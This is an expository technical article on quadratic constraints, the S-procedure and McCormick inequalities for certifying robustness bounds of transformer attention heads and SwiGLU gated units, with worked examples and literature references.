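# Quadratic constraints for query-key products and gated units in transformers

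## Attention scores, gated units and quadratic constraints

A transformer, the type of neural network used in most large language models, processes a sequence of vectors, one for each word or word fragment (a token), and combines information across tokens. Quadratic constraints are inequalities that describe what a component of a system can do to its input. Control engineers have long used them to prove that a system is stable or that its output stays within limits. For the activation functions of ordinary neural networks, these inequalities hold for every input. A transformer also multiplies signals computed from its input, and the useful inequalities for a product of two such signals hold only while the signals stay inside a known, bounded set.

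The inequalities are used to compute certificates. Let $p^\star$ be the largest value that some number computed from the network's output takes over a set of admissible inputs. The number might be the difference between the scores of two candidate next words, and the set might be all inputs within a small distance of a given one. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, defines a certificate as a number $r \ge p^\star$ that comes from a procedure valid for every instance, and its gap as $r - p^\star$. Testing individual inputs gives only lower bounds on $p^\star$, whereas a certificate is a proven upper bound. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, applied the idea to classifiers. They bounded the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one, so a certificate below zero proves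 that no admissible input gives that wrong class the higher score. A certificate with a large gap is still valid, but it is hard to use, because a high bound may mean either that the network is fragile or that the method is loose.

### One attention head

Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the tokens as they reach an attention head, the unit that moves information between positions. The head works at one position $i$ at a time. It forms a query from the token there, and a key and a value from every token $j$ that it may look at:

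$$q = W_Q z_i, \qquad k_j = W_K z_j, \qquad v_j = W_V z_j .$$

It then compares the query with each key, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax), and averages the values with those weights:

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}, \qquad y = \sum_j a_j v_j .$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Another matrix maps $y$ back to the dimension of a token, and the network adds the result to the token at position $i$.

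Each attention score $s_j$ is a scaled sum of $d_k$ products of a query coordinate and the matching key coordinate, and both factors can vary. In GPT-2 small, the model Ataei used for the experiments, $d_k$ is 64. Written in terms of the tokens, the score is $z_i^\top M z_j$ with $M = W_Q^\top W_K/\sqrt{d_k}$, which is linear in either token when the other is fixed and quadratic when both vary. If the token at position $i$ is fixed, the query is constant and the product no longer makes the problem hard. Ataei computes the exact worst case of such a head in polynomial time when the other tokens vary in boxes or ellipsoids. If the query also varies, the problem over boxes is NP-hard even with only two tokens.

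The second product is $a_j v_j$, the attention weight times the value. The weight depends on all the tokens through the scores, and the value depends on token $j$, so a single change to the input can change both factors. Earlier in the computation, layer normalization also divides each token by a number computed from that token. Ataei avoids handling this division by perturbing the tokens after normalization.

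### One SwiGLU layer

Between attention layers, a transformer passes each token separately through a feed-forward layer. In the older design this is a matrix, an activation function applied to each coordinate, and a second matrix. A gated unit has two matrices side by side at the start and multiplies their outputs. The common version, SwiGLU, is

$$z \;\mapsto\; W_o\big[\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g z) \odot W_v z\,\big], \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}},$$

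where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. (The lower-case $W_v$ belongs to the gated unit and has nothing to do with the $W_V$ of the attention head.) The factor $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g z)$ is the gate and $W_v z$ is the value branch. Both depend on $z$, so every hidden coordinate contains a product of two varying signals.

Shazeer (2020) introduced the design in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, which compared several gates in models of equal size and compute. On held-out text, the ReLU baseline reached a log-perplexity of 1.677 (lower is better), SwiGLU 1.636, and GEGLU, which uses the activation GELU in the gate, 1.633. A variant with no activation function, only the product of two linear maps, reached 1.648. This variant kept most of the improvement over ReLU, so the product matters to performance and isn't something a designer could drop just to make proofs easier.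 Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement.

The layer has since become standard. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), a paper on recovering the weights of such layers, notes that the two-branch product is absent from networks made of linear maps and coordinatewise activations. Quadratic constraints work best for those simpler networks.

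### Quadratic constraints, sectors and slopes

Suppose a component takes an input $x$ and returns $w = F(x)$. It satisfies the quadratic constraint given by a symmetric matrix $Q$ if

$$\begin{bmatrix} x \\ w \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}^{\top} Q \begin{bmatrix} x \\ w \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} \;\ge\; 0 \qquad \text{for every } x, \text{ with } w = F(x).$$

This is the definition in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019). The entry 1 lets the inequality contain linear terms and constants, so it can express conditions such as $w \ge 0$. Control theorists often leave it out, as in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026). A component usually satisfies many such constraints, and a proof can use any of them.

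The most familiar one is the sector bound. A scalar function lies in the sector $[\alpha, \beta]$ if

$$(w - \alpha x)(w - \beta x) \le 0 ,$$

which puts its graph between the lines $w = \alpha x$ and $w = \beta x$. Take ReLU, $w = \max(0, x)$. Its output is either $0$ or $x$, so $w(x - w) = 0$ always. For $\tanh$ the output lies strictly between $0$ and $x$ whenever $x \ne 0$, so $w(x-w) > 0$; at $x = 1$, for instance, $w \approx 0.76$ and the product is about $0.18$. Both functions therefore satisfy $w(x-w) \ge 0$, the sector $[0,1]$. In matrix form, after doubling,

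$$\begin{bmatrix} x \\ w \end{bmatrix}^{\top} \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ w \end{bmatrix} = 2w(x-w) \ge 0 .$$

SiLU is in the same sector, because $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)/x$ is a number between 0 and 1. The gate's activation function is thus no obstacle.

A sector bound limits the size of the output and leaves the function free to wiggle steeply between the two lines. A slope bound limits changes instead. For any two inputs, with $\Delta x$ and $\Delta w$ the differences in input and output,

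$$(\Delta w - \alpha\,\Delta x)(\Delta w - \beta\,\Delta x) \le 0 ,$$

so every chord of the graph has a slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. ReLU, $\tanh$ and the sigmoid all have slopes in $[0,1]$. The sigmoid is not in that sector, since its value at zero is one half, but any function with a slope bound and $F(0)=0$ is in the corresponding sector. Fazlyab and colleagues list the softmax, too, as slope-bounded in $[0,1]$. What resists this treatment in an attention head is the multiplication on either side of the softmax.

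A quadratic constraint can allow input-output pairs that the function never produces. For example, $x = 1$, $w = 0.5$ satisfies the sector inequality, but ReLU maps 1 to 1. Raghunathan and colleagues describe ReLU exactly by combining $w(w-x)=0$ with $w \ge 0$ and $w \ge x$. No finite list of quadratic inequalities describes $\tanh$ exactly, so a proof that relies on such a list also covers some pairs that never occur.

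### The S-procedure

To use the constraints, one has to derive one quadratic inequality from others. The S-procedure does this by adding the known inequalities with nonnegative weights, called multipliers. Let $f$ and $g_1, \dots, g_m$ be quadratic functions of a vector $\xi$, and suppose there are multipliers $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m \ge 0$ with

$$f(\xi) - \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(\xi) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } \xi .$$

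Then $f(\xi) \ge 0$ at every point where all the $g_i(\xi)$ are nonnegative. At such a point, each $\lambda_i g_i(\xi)$ is nonnegative, so $f(\xi) \ge \sum_i \lambda_i g_i(\xi) \ge 0$.

A network with a single neuron shows the method at work. Let the input satisfy $|x| \le 1$, let $w$ be the neuron's output, and let the network return $2w - x$. The two known inequalities are $1 - x^2 \ge 0$, for the input set, and $w(x-w) \ge 0$, for the neuron. Expanding the right-hand side confirms that

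$$1 - (2w - x) \;=\; \tfrac12\,(1 - x^2) \;+\; 2\,w(x-w) \;+\; \tfrac12\,(1 - 2w + x)^2 .$$

With multipliers $\tfrac12$ and $2$, the remaining term is a square, so the output never exceeds 1. For a ReLU, the output is $|x|$ and its true maximum is 1, so the gap is zero. For $\tanh$, the true maximum is about 0.53, so the same certificate has a gap of about 0.47. This gap arises because the proof uses only the sector of $\tanh$, and the output can reach 1 for other functions in that sector.

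For a real network, the multipliers are found numerically by solving a semidefinite program. Such a program minimizes a linear function of some unknowns while keeping a symmetric matrix positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue. The matrix must depend linearly on the unknowns, though constant terms are allowed. The search for multipliers has this form because a quadratic function is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its matrix of coefficients is positive semidefinite, and both the multipliers and the bound $r$ to be minimized enter that matrix linearly. Semidefinite programs are convex, and standard solvers handle them efficiently at moderate size.

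For a multilayer network, Fazlyab and colleagues stack the input and all the activation outputs into one long vector. They replace the activation functions with quadratic constraints: one group for the input set, at least one constraint per neuron, and optional ones that compare pairs of neurons with the same activation function. If the solver finds multipliers that make the sum of the constraint matrices and the matrix for the claim negative semidefinite (their sign convention), the claim holds for every vector that satisfies the constraints, and therefore for the network. Adding constraints tightens the bound but makes the program larger.

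The same inequalities can also be used to prove stability. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, give each neuron its own multiplier in the sector constraint above and use the result to train controllers that provably keep a physical system stable. Vahedi Noori and colleagues bound how much a recurrent ReLU network can amplify the energy of an input signal. Both proofs rely on the sector bound holding for inputs of any size, because how large the signals inside the loop will become is not known in advance.

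### When the S-procedure loses something

The proof above shows only that multipliers imply the inequality. The converse holds for a single constraint $g(\xi) \ge 0$ if $g$ is strictly positive at some point. Vladimir Yakubovich proved this result, the S-lemma, in 1971, and it does not require convexity. The converse can fail without such a point. *ORF 523 Lecture 12* (Ahmadi and Hall, 2017) gives the example $g = -x^2$ and $f = x - x^2$. The constraint allows only $x = 0$, where $f$ is zero, but no multiplier works because the linear term of $f$ dominates just below zero. When a strictly positive point exists, the S-procedure finds the exact worst case of a quadratic function on one ball or ellipsoid.

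*A Survey of the S-Lemma* (Pólik and Terlaky, 2007) shows with explicit matrices that the converse can fail with only two constraints. Another of its examples involves a product: if $u^2 \ge 1$, $v^2 \ge 1$, $u \ge 0$ and $v \ge 0$, then $uv \ge 1$, but no multipliers prove it. With weights $a$ and $b$ on the first two inequalities, the remaining quadratic part is $uv - au^2 - bv^2$. For this to be nonnegative everywhere, $a$ and $b$ must both be zero (set $v = 0$, then $u = 0$), but $uv$ alone is negative whenever $u$ and $v$ have opposite signs. Multiplying constraints with each other before adding them does give a proof. Since $u \ge 1$ and $v \ge 1$, we have $(u-1)(v-1) \ge 0$, so $uv \ge u + v - 1 \ge 1$.

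A box in $n$ dimensions gives $n$ constraints and every neuron adds more, so the S-procedure may be conservative for nearly all network certificates. It can still be exact with more than one constraint, as in the case of the ReLU neuron, which has two constraints and zero gap. Ahmadi and Hall state that, in general, the semidefinite program still returns a valid bound, which may or may not be exact.

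### Where products stop fitting

Knowing the input range of an activation function can tighten its sector bound but isn't essential. For example, $\tanh$ lies in the sector $[0,1]$ on the whole real line and in the narrower sector $[0.76, 1]$ on $[-1,1]$. A product $w = xy$ has no sector that holds for all $x$ and $y$, since doubling both factors quadruples $w$. The equation $w - xy = 0$ is quadratic, always holds, and is useful in relaxations with lifted variables, but on its own it does not bound $w$.

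Bounds on the factors give bounds on their product. Liao, Hemati and Seiler (2022), in *Quadratic Constraints for Local Stability Analysis of Quadratic Systems*, note that $(xy)^2 \le x^2$ on the unit disc, because $y^2 \le 1$ there. The inequality fails for every nonzero $x$ when $|y| > 1$. In attention, the softmax keeps each weight $a_j$ between 0 and 1 but does not bound the value $v_j$. The product $a_j v_j$ is therefore never larger in size than $v_j$, but a small change in the weight can still change the product a lot if the value is large. The formulas for queries, keys and the two branches of a gated unit do not bound them, so bounds must come from the set of admissible inputs or from another part of the network before one can write a constraint for their product.

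## Why a product of two signals has no global sector or slope bound

Take $w = xy$ and suppose that some constant $L$ limits its gain:

$$w^2 \le L^2 (x^2 + y^2) \qquad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y .$$

With $x = y = t$ this becomes $t^4 \le 2L^2t^2$, which is false once $t^2 > 2L^2$. For $L = 10$ the inequality fails when $t$ exceeds about 14.1, and a larger $L$ only raises that threshold. A bound does hold if the signals are limited in size. *An input-output inspired method for permissible perturbation amplitude* (2020), a paper on fluid flow, illustrates this with the square $f = a^2$. The gain equals the largest size that $a$ can reach: $f^2 \le 0.5^2 a^2$ holds while $|a| \le 0.5$, but only the weaker $f^2 \le a^2$ holds while $|a| \le 1$.

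No cleverer inequality avoids the problem. Any quadratic inequality in $1$, $x$, $y$ and $w$ has the form

$$a\,w^2 + (b\,x + c\,y + d)\,w + p(x,y) \ge 0 ,$$

where $p$ is a polynomial of degree at most two. At $x = y = t$ the left side is $a\,t^4 + (b+c)\,t^3$ plus terms of lower degree. If $a$ is negative, the term in $t^4$ eventually outweighs everything else and the inequality fails. So in every constraint that holds on all of $w = xy$, the coefficient of $w^2$ is zero or positive. The gain bound above has coefficient $-1$. A sector bound, $-(w - \alpha x)(w - \beta x) \ge 0$, also has coefficient $-1$, and taking $y$ or a fixed combination of $x$ and $y$ as the input doesn't change that.

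When $a = 0$, the cubic terms must also vanish. They equal $(b+c)t^3$ along $x = y = t$ and $(c-b)t^3$ along $x = t$, $y = -t$. Since $t^3$ takes both signs, both coefficients must be zero, so $b = c = 0$. A global constraint with no $w^2$ term therefore has no $xw$ or $yw$ term either, which matters for stability proofs.

### The constraints that do hold everywhere

Besides the equation $w - xy = 0$, every square gives a global constraint, such as $(w - x)^2 \ge 0$, although that one holds for any two numbers and carries no information about multiplication. Combining the two kinds gives something more useful:

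$$(x-y)^2 - 2(w - xy) = x^2 + y^2 - 2w \ge 0 .$$

Using $(x+y)^2$ instead of $(x-y)^2$, with the opposite sign on the equation, gives $x^2 + y^2 + 2w \ge 0$. The two inequalities together imply $|w| \le \tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$ for all $x$ and $y$. This limits $w$, but the limit grows with the square of the inputs, whereas a gain bound allows only a fixed multiple of their size.

For scalar $x$ and $y$, nothing else exists. Every global quadratic constraint has the form

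$$v^\top S\, v + \mu\,(w - xy) \ge 0, \qquad v = (1, x, y, w),$$

with $S$ positive semidefinite and $\mu$ a number of either sign. The proof uses biquadratic forms, which are polynomials quadratic in each of two groups of variables. Substitute $x = x_1/x_2$ and $y = y_1/y_2$ into the constraint and multiply by $x_2^2y_2^2$. The result is a biquadratic form in $(x_1,x_2)$ and $(y_1,y_2)$, and it is nonnegative because the constraint holds everywhere. Cui, Qi and Xu (2025), in *Positive Semidefinite and Sum of Squares Biquadratic Polynomials*, use a theorem of David Hilbert from 1888 to show that every such form is a sum of three squares. They also prove that a nonnegative form is a sum of squares exactly when a certain shift makes its coefficient matrix positive semidefinite. The shift adds a number $\gamma$ to one symmetric pair of entries and subtracts it from another. With $x_2 = y_2 =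 1$, it amounts to adding $2\gamma(w - xy)$, a multiple of the equation.

One of their examples, in the notation used here, is

$$w^2 + 12x^2 + 12y^2 + 2 + 4wx + 4wy + 8w + 8xy + 2x + 2y .$$

The expression's coefficient matrix has an eigenvalue of about $-2.61$, so the expression is negative for some triples $(x,y,w)$. Subtracting $6(w - xy)$ replaces $8w + 8xy$ with $2w + 14xy$ and does not change the expression's value when $w = xy$. The smallest eigenvalue is then about $0.21$, so the original expression is positive whenever $w = xy$.

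The same list follows more quickly from a lemma that *S-Lemma with Equality and Its Applications* (Xia, 2014) traces to Finsler's work of 1937. In the version in *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019), if a quadratic form is nonnegative wherever a second, indefinite form equals zero, then subtracting a suitable multiple of the second form from the first leaves a positive semidefinite form. Here the second form is $w - xy$, with $w$ multiplied by a fourth variable to make every term quadratic.

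For vectors the list can be incomplete. *Sum of Squares Decompositions for Structured Biquadratic Forms* (2025) recounts two classical results on when nonnegative biquadratic forms are sums of squares. Calderón proved in 1973 that they always are when one of the two groups of variables has only two members, which covers a scalar times a vector. In 1975, Choi found a nonnegative form with three variables in each group that is not a sum of squares. It corresponds to two-dimensional $x$ and $y$ with a separate variable for each of the four products $x_iy_j$. Some constraints on those products therefore hold for all $x$ and $y$ but cannot be written as a positive semidefinite form plus multiples of the equations between the products. The same is true for queries and keys with 64 coordinates. The sign argument still applies to a query-key score $s$. If the query and key both equal $t$ in one coordinate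 and zero elsewhere, $s$ grows like $t^2$, so the coefficient of $s^2$ cannot be negative.

### Why they are not enough for a proof

The S-procedure treats $x$, $y$ and $w$ as free variables, so the weighted sum of constraints has to prove the claim for all their values. Suppose the claim is $f \ge 0$ and $f$ contains $-w^2$, as a gain bound does. Subtracting nonnegative multiples of global constraints leaves the coefficient of $w^2$ at $-1$ or lower, and the equation $w = xy$ contributes nothing to that coefficient. The remainder is therefore negative for large $w$, whatever the multipliers.

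Stability proofs run into the same obstacle in another place. Let a system have state $z$ and dynamics $\dot z = Az + Bw$, where $w$ is the product of two coordinates of $z$. The usual proof looks for a positive definite matrix $P$ such that $V = z^\top P z$ decreases over time. Liao and colleagues look for multipliers $\xi_i \ge 0$ with

$$2\,z^\top P\,(Az + Bw) + \sum_i \xi_i\, q_i(z,w) \;<\; -\epsilon\,|z|^2 \qquad \text{for all } (z,w) \ne 0 ,$$

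where the inequalities $q_i(z,w) \ge 0$ are the constraints on the product, $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, and $w$ counts as a free variable. The first term is the derivative of $V$, which contains no $w^2$. The constraints must supply a negative $w^2$ term, and global ones cannot. Allowing equality doesn't help. Without a $w^2$ term, anything linear in $w$ would push the left side past every limit for large $w$ of one sign, and global constraints without $w^2$ have no cross terms with which to cancel $2z^\top PBw$. The condition then holds only if $B = 0$, that is, if the product has no effect on the system. Sums of several products can escape this: in fluid-flow models the quadratic terms conserve energy, which *Regional Stability Analysis of Transitional Fluid Flows* (2021) describes as one of the only properties they have globally.

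A system containing a product of two signals can be globally stable even though no quadratic Lyapunov function proves it on the whole plane. Consider $\dot x = -x + xy$ and $\dot y = -y$. Every trajectory tends to zero, because $y$ decays and $x$ also decays once $y$ drops below 1. At $y = 2$, however, $x$ is still growing, and for large $x$ so is every positive definite quadratic $V$. In the region $y < 1$, $V = x^2 + y^2$ decreases along trajectories everywhere except at the origin.

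### Differences of products

For slopes, compare two pairs of inputs, $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$. Let $m_x$ and $m_y$ be the averages of the two $x$ values and the two $y$ values, and let $\Delta x = x_1 - x_2$ and $\Delta y = y_1 - y_2$. Then $x_1 = m_x + \tfrac12\Delta x$ and $x_2 = m_x - \tfrac12\Delta x$, and likewise for $y$. Both products contain $m_xm_y + \tfrac14\Delta x\,\Delta y$, which cancels in the subtraction and leaves

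$$x_1y_1 - x_2y_2 = m_y\,\Delta x + m_x\,\Delta y .$$

The identity is exact for changes of any size. The product's slope with respect to $x$ is the average value of $y$, and its slope with respect to $y$ is the average value of $x$. Raising $x$ by $0.1$ adds $1$ to the product when $y = 10$ and $100$ when $y = 1000$. Since $y$ can be arbitrarily large, no fixed slope bound holds for all $y$.

It also shows what a bounding set achieves. If $|x| \le X$ and $|y| \le Y$ for both pairs, the averages obey the same limits, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

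$$|\Delta w| \le \sqrt{X^2 + Y^2}\;\sqrt{\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2} .$$

The gain is easier to bound because only $y$ needs a limit. If $|y| \le Y$, then $|w| \le Y|x|$ for every $x$. Shah and Cortés (2025) use this in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, where the system contains products of the state and the control input. They treat the state as an uncertain gain on the input and design a controller that keeps the state in a bounded region.

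### Dot-product attention

An attention head has a global gain bound because its output is a weighted average of the value vectors, so it is never longer than the longest of them. Ataei uses the same fact to bound the output from below before any optimization, because the average's component along any direction cannot be less than the smallest component among the value vectors.

The counterpart of a slope bound for vectors is a Lipschitz bound, which limits the distance between two outputs to a constant times the distance between the inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no such constant over all inputs, in any $p$-norm. Their argument is easiest to follow when each of the $N$ tokens is a single number. Let token $i$ attend to token $j$ with score $c\,x_ix_j$, where $c$ is a nonzero constant, and let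 the values be the tokens themselves. If $x_i = 0$, all scores are zero and every token receives weight $1/N$. The derivative of the output at position $i$ with respect to $x_i$ is then

$$c \cdot \mathrm{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_N) + \frac1N ,$$

and the variance of the tokens has no upper limit.

Let $c = 1$, and take two tokens, $0$ and $100$. The output at the first position is their average, 50. Moving the first token from $0$ to $0.01$ raises the score of the second from 0 to 1 and its weight from $0.50$ to $0.73$, so the output rises to about 73. The slope grows with the square of the large token because that token is both the key that multiplies the change in the query and the value that multiplies the change in the weight. Kim and colleagues showed that adding biases to queries and keys does not remove the problem. Replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance does, provided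 that queries and keys share one matrix and the values pass through an additional one. Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, observe that none of the Lipschitz variants has become popular in large deployed networks.

On bounded inputs a Lipschitz constant exists, since attention is a smooth function. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, computed an explicit bound for $n$ tokens of length at most $R$:

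$$\mathrm{Lip} \;\le\; \sqrt3\,\|V\|\,\Big(\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1) + n\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $V$ is the value matrix, $A$ combines the query and key matrices with the usual scaling, and the norms are largest singular values. For large $R$ the bound grows like $R^2\sqrt n$. The same paper contains a result that seems to point the other way. Fix almost any input and scale it up, and the local slope stops growing with $R$ and stays below roughly $\|V\|\sqrt n$. The reason is saturation: as the scores spread apart, nearly all the weight goes to one token, and a small change no longer shifts it. The exceptions are inputs with a tie for the highest score, such as the zero token above. They have zero volume, but a certificate has to cover them if they lie in the bounding set, and at any finite $R$ the inputs close to them have steep slopes as well.

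Castin and colleagues found that the local Lipschitz constant in BERT, an early transformer, grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$ on ordinary text and like $\sqrt n$ on inputs constructed to make it large. A trained model can therefore reach the worst-case growth rate of $\sqrt n$.

A certificate around one given input can get by with less than a Lipschitz constant. It has to compare perturbed inputs only with the original, not with each other. Havens and colleagues use this to certify vision transformers on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and SVHN without altering the attention layers. With the matrix $M$ that turns two tokens into a score, the change they have to bound is

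$$\Delta z_i^\top M z_j + z_i^\top M\,\Delta z_j + \Delta z_i^\top M\,\Delta z_j .$$

The terms with a single $\Delta$ scale with the original input, and the last term scales with the square of the perturbation. That last term appears because we expand around an endpoint instead of the average. The advantage of using an endpoint is that $z_i$ and $z_j$ are known, whereas the averages depend on the unknown perturbation.

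### Which gated units keep a bound

The same test sorts the gated units. Write $g$ for the input of the gate and $u$ for the value branch.

| Product | Factors with a fixed limit | Global gain or sector bound | Global slope bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear gate, $gu$ | none | no | no |
| ReGLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(g)\,u$ | none | no | no |
| GEGLU, $\mathrm{GELU}(g)\,u$ | none | no | no |
| SwiGLU, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$ | none | no | no |
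| GLU, $\sigma(g)\,u$ | the gate | yes | no |
| LSTM product, $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ | both | yes | yes |

For positive $t$, ReLU, GELU and SiLU all return at least $t/2$. Setting $g = u = t$ in ReGLU, GEGLU or SwiGLU therefore gives an output of at least $t^2/2$ from inputs of combined length $\sqrt2\,t$, so the gain is at least $t/(2\sqrt2)$, which grows without bound. These products are all zero at the origin, so a slope bound would imply a gain bound, and they therefore have no slope bound either. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026), which derives Lipschitz bounds for SwiGLU blocks with normalized inputs, points out that squared ReLU behaves in the same way. Squared ReLU has only one branch, so the unbounded gain comes from quadratic growth and not from having two matrices.

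The original GLU has a sigmoid gate, which keeps $\sigma(g)$ between 0 and 1. With $w = \sigma(g)u$,

$$w(u - w) = \sigma(g)\big(1 - \sigma(g)\big)u^2 \ge 0 ,$$

so $w$ lies in the sector $[0,1]$ with respect to $u$, for every $g$. The coefficient of $w^2$ is $-1$, as a gain proof requires. The slope is another matter. At $g = 0$ the derivative with respect to $g$ is $u/4$, and $u$ can be as large as one likes. A proof that compares the unit's output with zero can use GLU's sector globally, but one that compares two perturbed outputs needs a limit on $u$.

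The LSTM, a recurrent network, uses the product $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$. This product lies between $0$ and $\tanh(y)$, and hence between $0$ and $y$, so it is in the sector $[0,1]$ with respect to $y$. Its partial derivatives in $x$ and $y$ are at most $\tfrac14$ and $1$ in absolute value, so its Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt{17}/4 \approx 1.03$. An LSTM also multiplies a sigmoid by its cell state, which no activation function bounds, so that product, like GLU, has no global Lipschitz constant.

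## Constraints on a box: McCormick inequalities and planes for dot products

The simplest bounding set for a product is a box, which gives each factor its own interval: $l_x \le x \le u_x$ and $l_y \le y \le u_y$. On a box, the differences $x - l_x$, $u_x - x$, $y - l_y$ and $u_y - y$ are all nonnegative, so multiplying one that contains $x$ by one that contains $y$ gives a valid inequality. The proof of $uv \ge 1$ from $u \ge 1$ and $v \ge 1$ used the same step. Expanding the four possible pairs and writing $w$ for $xy$ gives

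$$\begin{aligned}
(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge 0 \;&\Rightarrow\; w \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y,\\
(u_x-x)(u_y-y)\ge 0 \;&\Rightarrow\; w \ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y,\\
(x-l_x)(u_y-y)\ge 0 \;&\Rightarrow\; w \le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y,\\
(u_x-x)(y-l_y)\ge 0 \;&\Rightarrow\; w \le l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y .
\end{aligned}$$

These are the McCormick inequalities, from Garth McCormick's 1976 paper on global optimization. *Extended Formulations for Convex Hulls of Some Bilinear Functions* (Gupte, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2017) uses them for factors between 0 and 1, where they reduce to $w \ge 0$, $w \ge x + y - 1$, $w \le x$ and $w \le y$.

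No other linear inequality in $x$, $y$ and $w$ can improve on the McCormick inequalities. The product $xy$ is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so every point on the surface $w = xy$ over the box is a weighted average of the four points above the corners. Those four points are the vertices of a tetrahedron, which is the convex hull of the surface, and the McCormick inequalities define its four faces.

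All four inequalities are linear in $w$, so they lack the negative $w^2$ term that a gain proof needs. Multiplying a lower-bound inequality by an upper-bound inequality supplies this term. If $L$ is one of the lower bounds and $U$ is one of the upper bounds, then $(w - L)(U - w) \ge 0$ holds on the box, and its coefficient of $w^2$ is $-1$.

### How far the bounds are from the product

Let $m_x$ and $m_y$ be the midpoints of the two intervals and $a$ and $b$ their half-widths. With the rescaled variables $\hat x = (x - m_x)/a$ and $\hat y = (y - m_y)/b$, which run from $-1$ to $1$, the product becomes

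$$xy = m_xm_y + m_y(x - m_x) + m_x(y - m_y) + ab\,\hat x\hat y .$$

Everything except the last term is linear, and a linear bound can reproduce it exactly. For the last term, the four McCormick inequalities combine into

$$|\hat x + \hat y| - 1 \;\le\; \hat x\hat y \;\le\; 1 - |\hat x - \hat y| .$$

At the center of the box, $\hat x\hat y$ is zero and the two bounds are $-1$ and $1$, so the gap on each side is $ab$. This is the largest gap anywhere in the box. Where $\hat x + \hat y \ge 0$, the gap on the lower side is $ab(1-\hat x)(1-\hat y)$. A product of two nonnegative numbers is at most the square of their average, so this gap is at most $ab\,\big(1 - \tfrac12(\hat x+\hat y)\big)^2 \le ab$. The other cases follow by symmetry.

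Take $x$ in $[1,3]$ and $y$ in $[-1,1]$, so that $a = b = 1$. The inequalities are

$$w \ge -x + y + 1, \qquad w \ge x + 3y - 3, \qquad w \le x + y - 1, \qquad w \le -x + 3y + 3 .$$

At the center, $(2, 0)$, the product is 0 and the inequalities allow values from $-1$ to $1$. At $(2, 0.5)$, the product is 1 and they allow values from $0.5$ to $1.5$. Multiplying the two intervals gives only the much wider range $[-3, 3]$ at both points.

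A proof can use these inequalities through the S-procedure, like any other constraint. Suppose we want to bound $w - 2y$, whose true maximum on this box is 1. The bound $w \le x + y - 1$ alone gives $w - 2y \le x - y - 1$, which can be as large as 3. The bound $w \le -x + 3y + 3$ alone also gives 3. Adding the two with multipliers of one half gives $w \le 2y + 1$, so $w - 2y \le 1$, which matches the true maximum.

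Many verifiers keep only one upper and one lower plane for each product, which reduces accuracy. The following table compares lower bounds over the whole box, and upper bounds behave the same way. The mean is taken uniformly over the box.

| Lower bound on $xy$ | Gap at the center | Largest gap | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One McCormick plane | $ab$ | $4ab$ | $ab$ |
| Average of the two planes | $ab$ | $2ab$ | $ab$ |
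| Best convex quadratic | $ab$ | $ab$ | $\tfrac23 ab$ |
| Both planes together | $ab$ | $ab$ | $\tfrac13 ab$ |

A single McCormick plane touches the surface along two edges of the box and is $4ab$ away at the corner opposite the one where those edges meet. In the example, $-x + y + 1$ equals $-1$ at $(3,1)$, where the product is 3. With both planes, the mean gap is $ab/3$, because it equals $ab$ times the mean of $1 - |\hat x+\hat y|$, and $|\hat x + \hat y|$ averages $\tfrac23$.

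No plane has a mean gap below $ab$. The mean of a plane over a box is its value at the center. At the two corners where $\hat x$ and $\hat y$ have opposite signs, $\hat x\hat y = -1$, so a plane below the product is at most $-1$ at both corners and therefore at the center, which is halfway between them. Ataei extends this argument to networks, where it limits how tight any method that bounds one operation at a time can be. Only a smaller box lowers this limit, for example one made by splitting an interval in two.

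The quadratic bound comes from Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, who proved that among convex quadratic lower bounds this one has the smallest mean gap:

$$xy + \frac{b}{2a}(x-m_x)^2 + \frac{a}{2b}(y-m_y)^2 - ab .$$

Its gap is $ab\,(1 - \tfrac12\hat x^2 - \tfrac12\hat y^2)$, which is nonnegative on and inside the ellipse through the box's four corners, so the bound also holds somewhat outside the box.

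### From one product to a dot product

If every query and key coordinate varied independently in its own interval, bounding each product in a query-key score separately would give the exact maximum of the score. No two products would share a variable, so they could all reach their maxima at once. Each would do so at a corner of its box, where the McCormick inequalities are exact.

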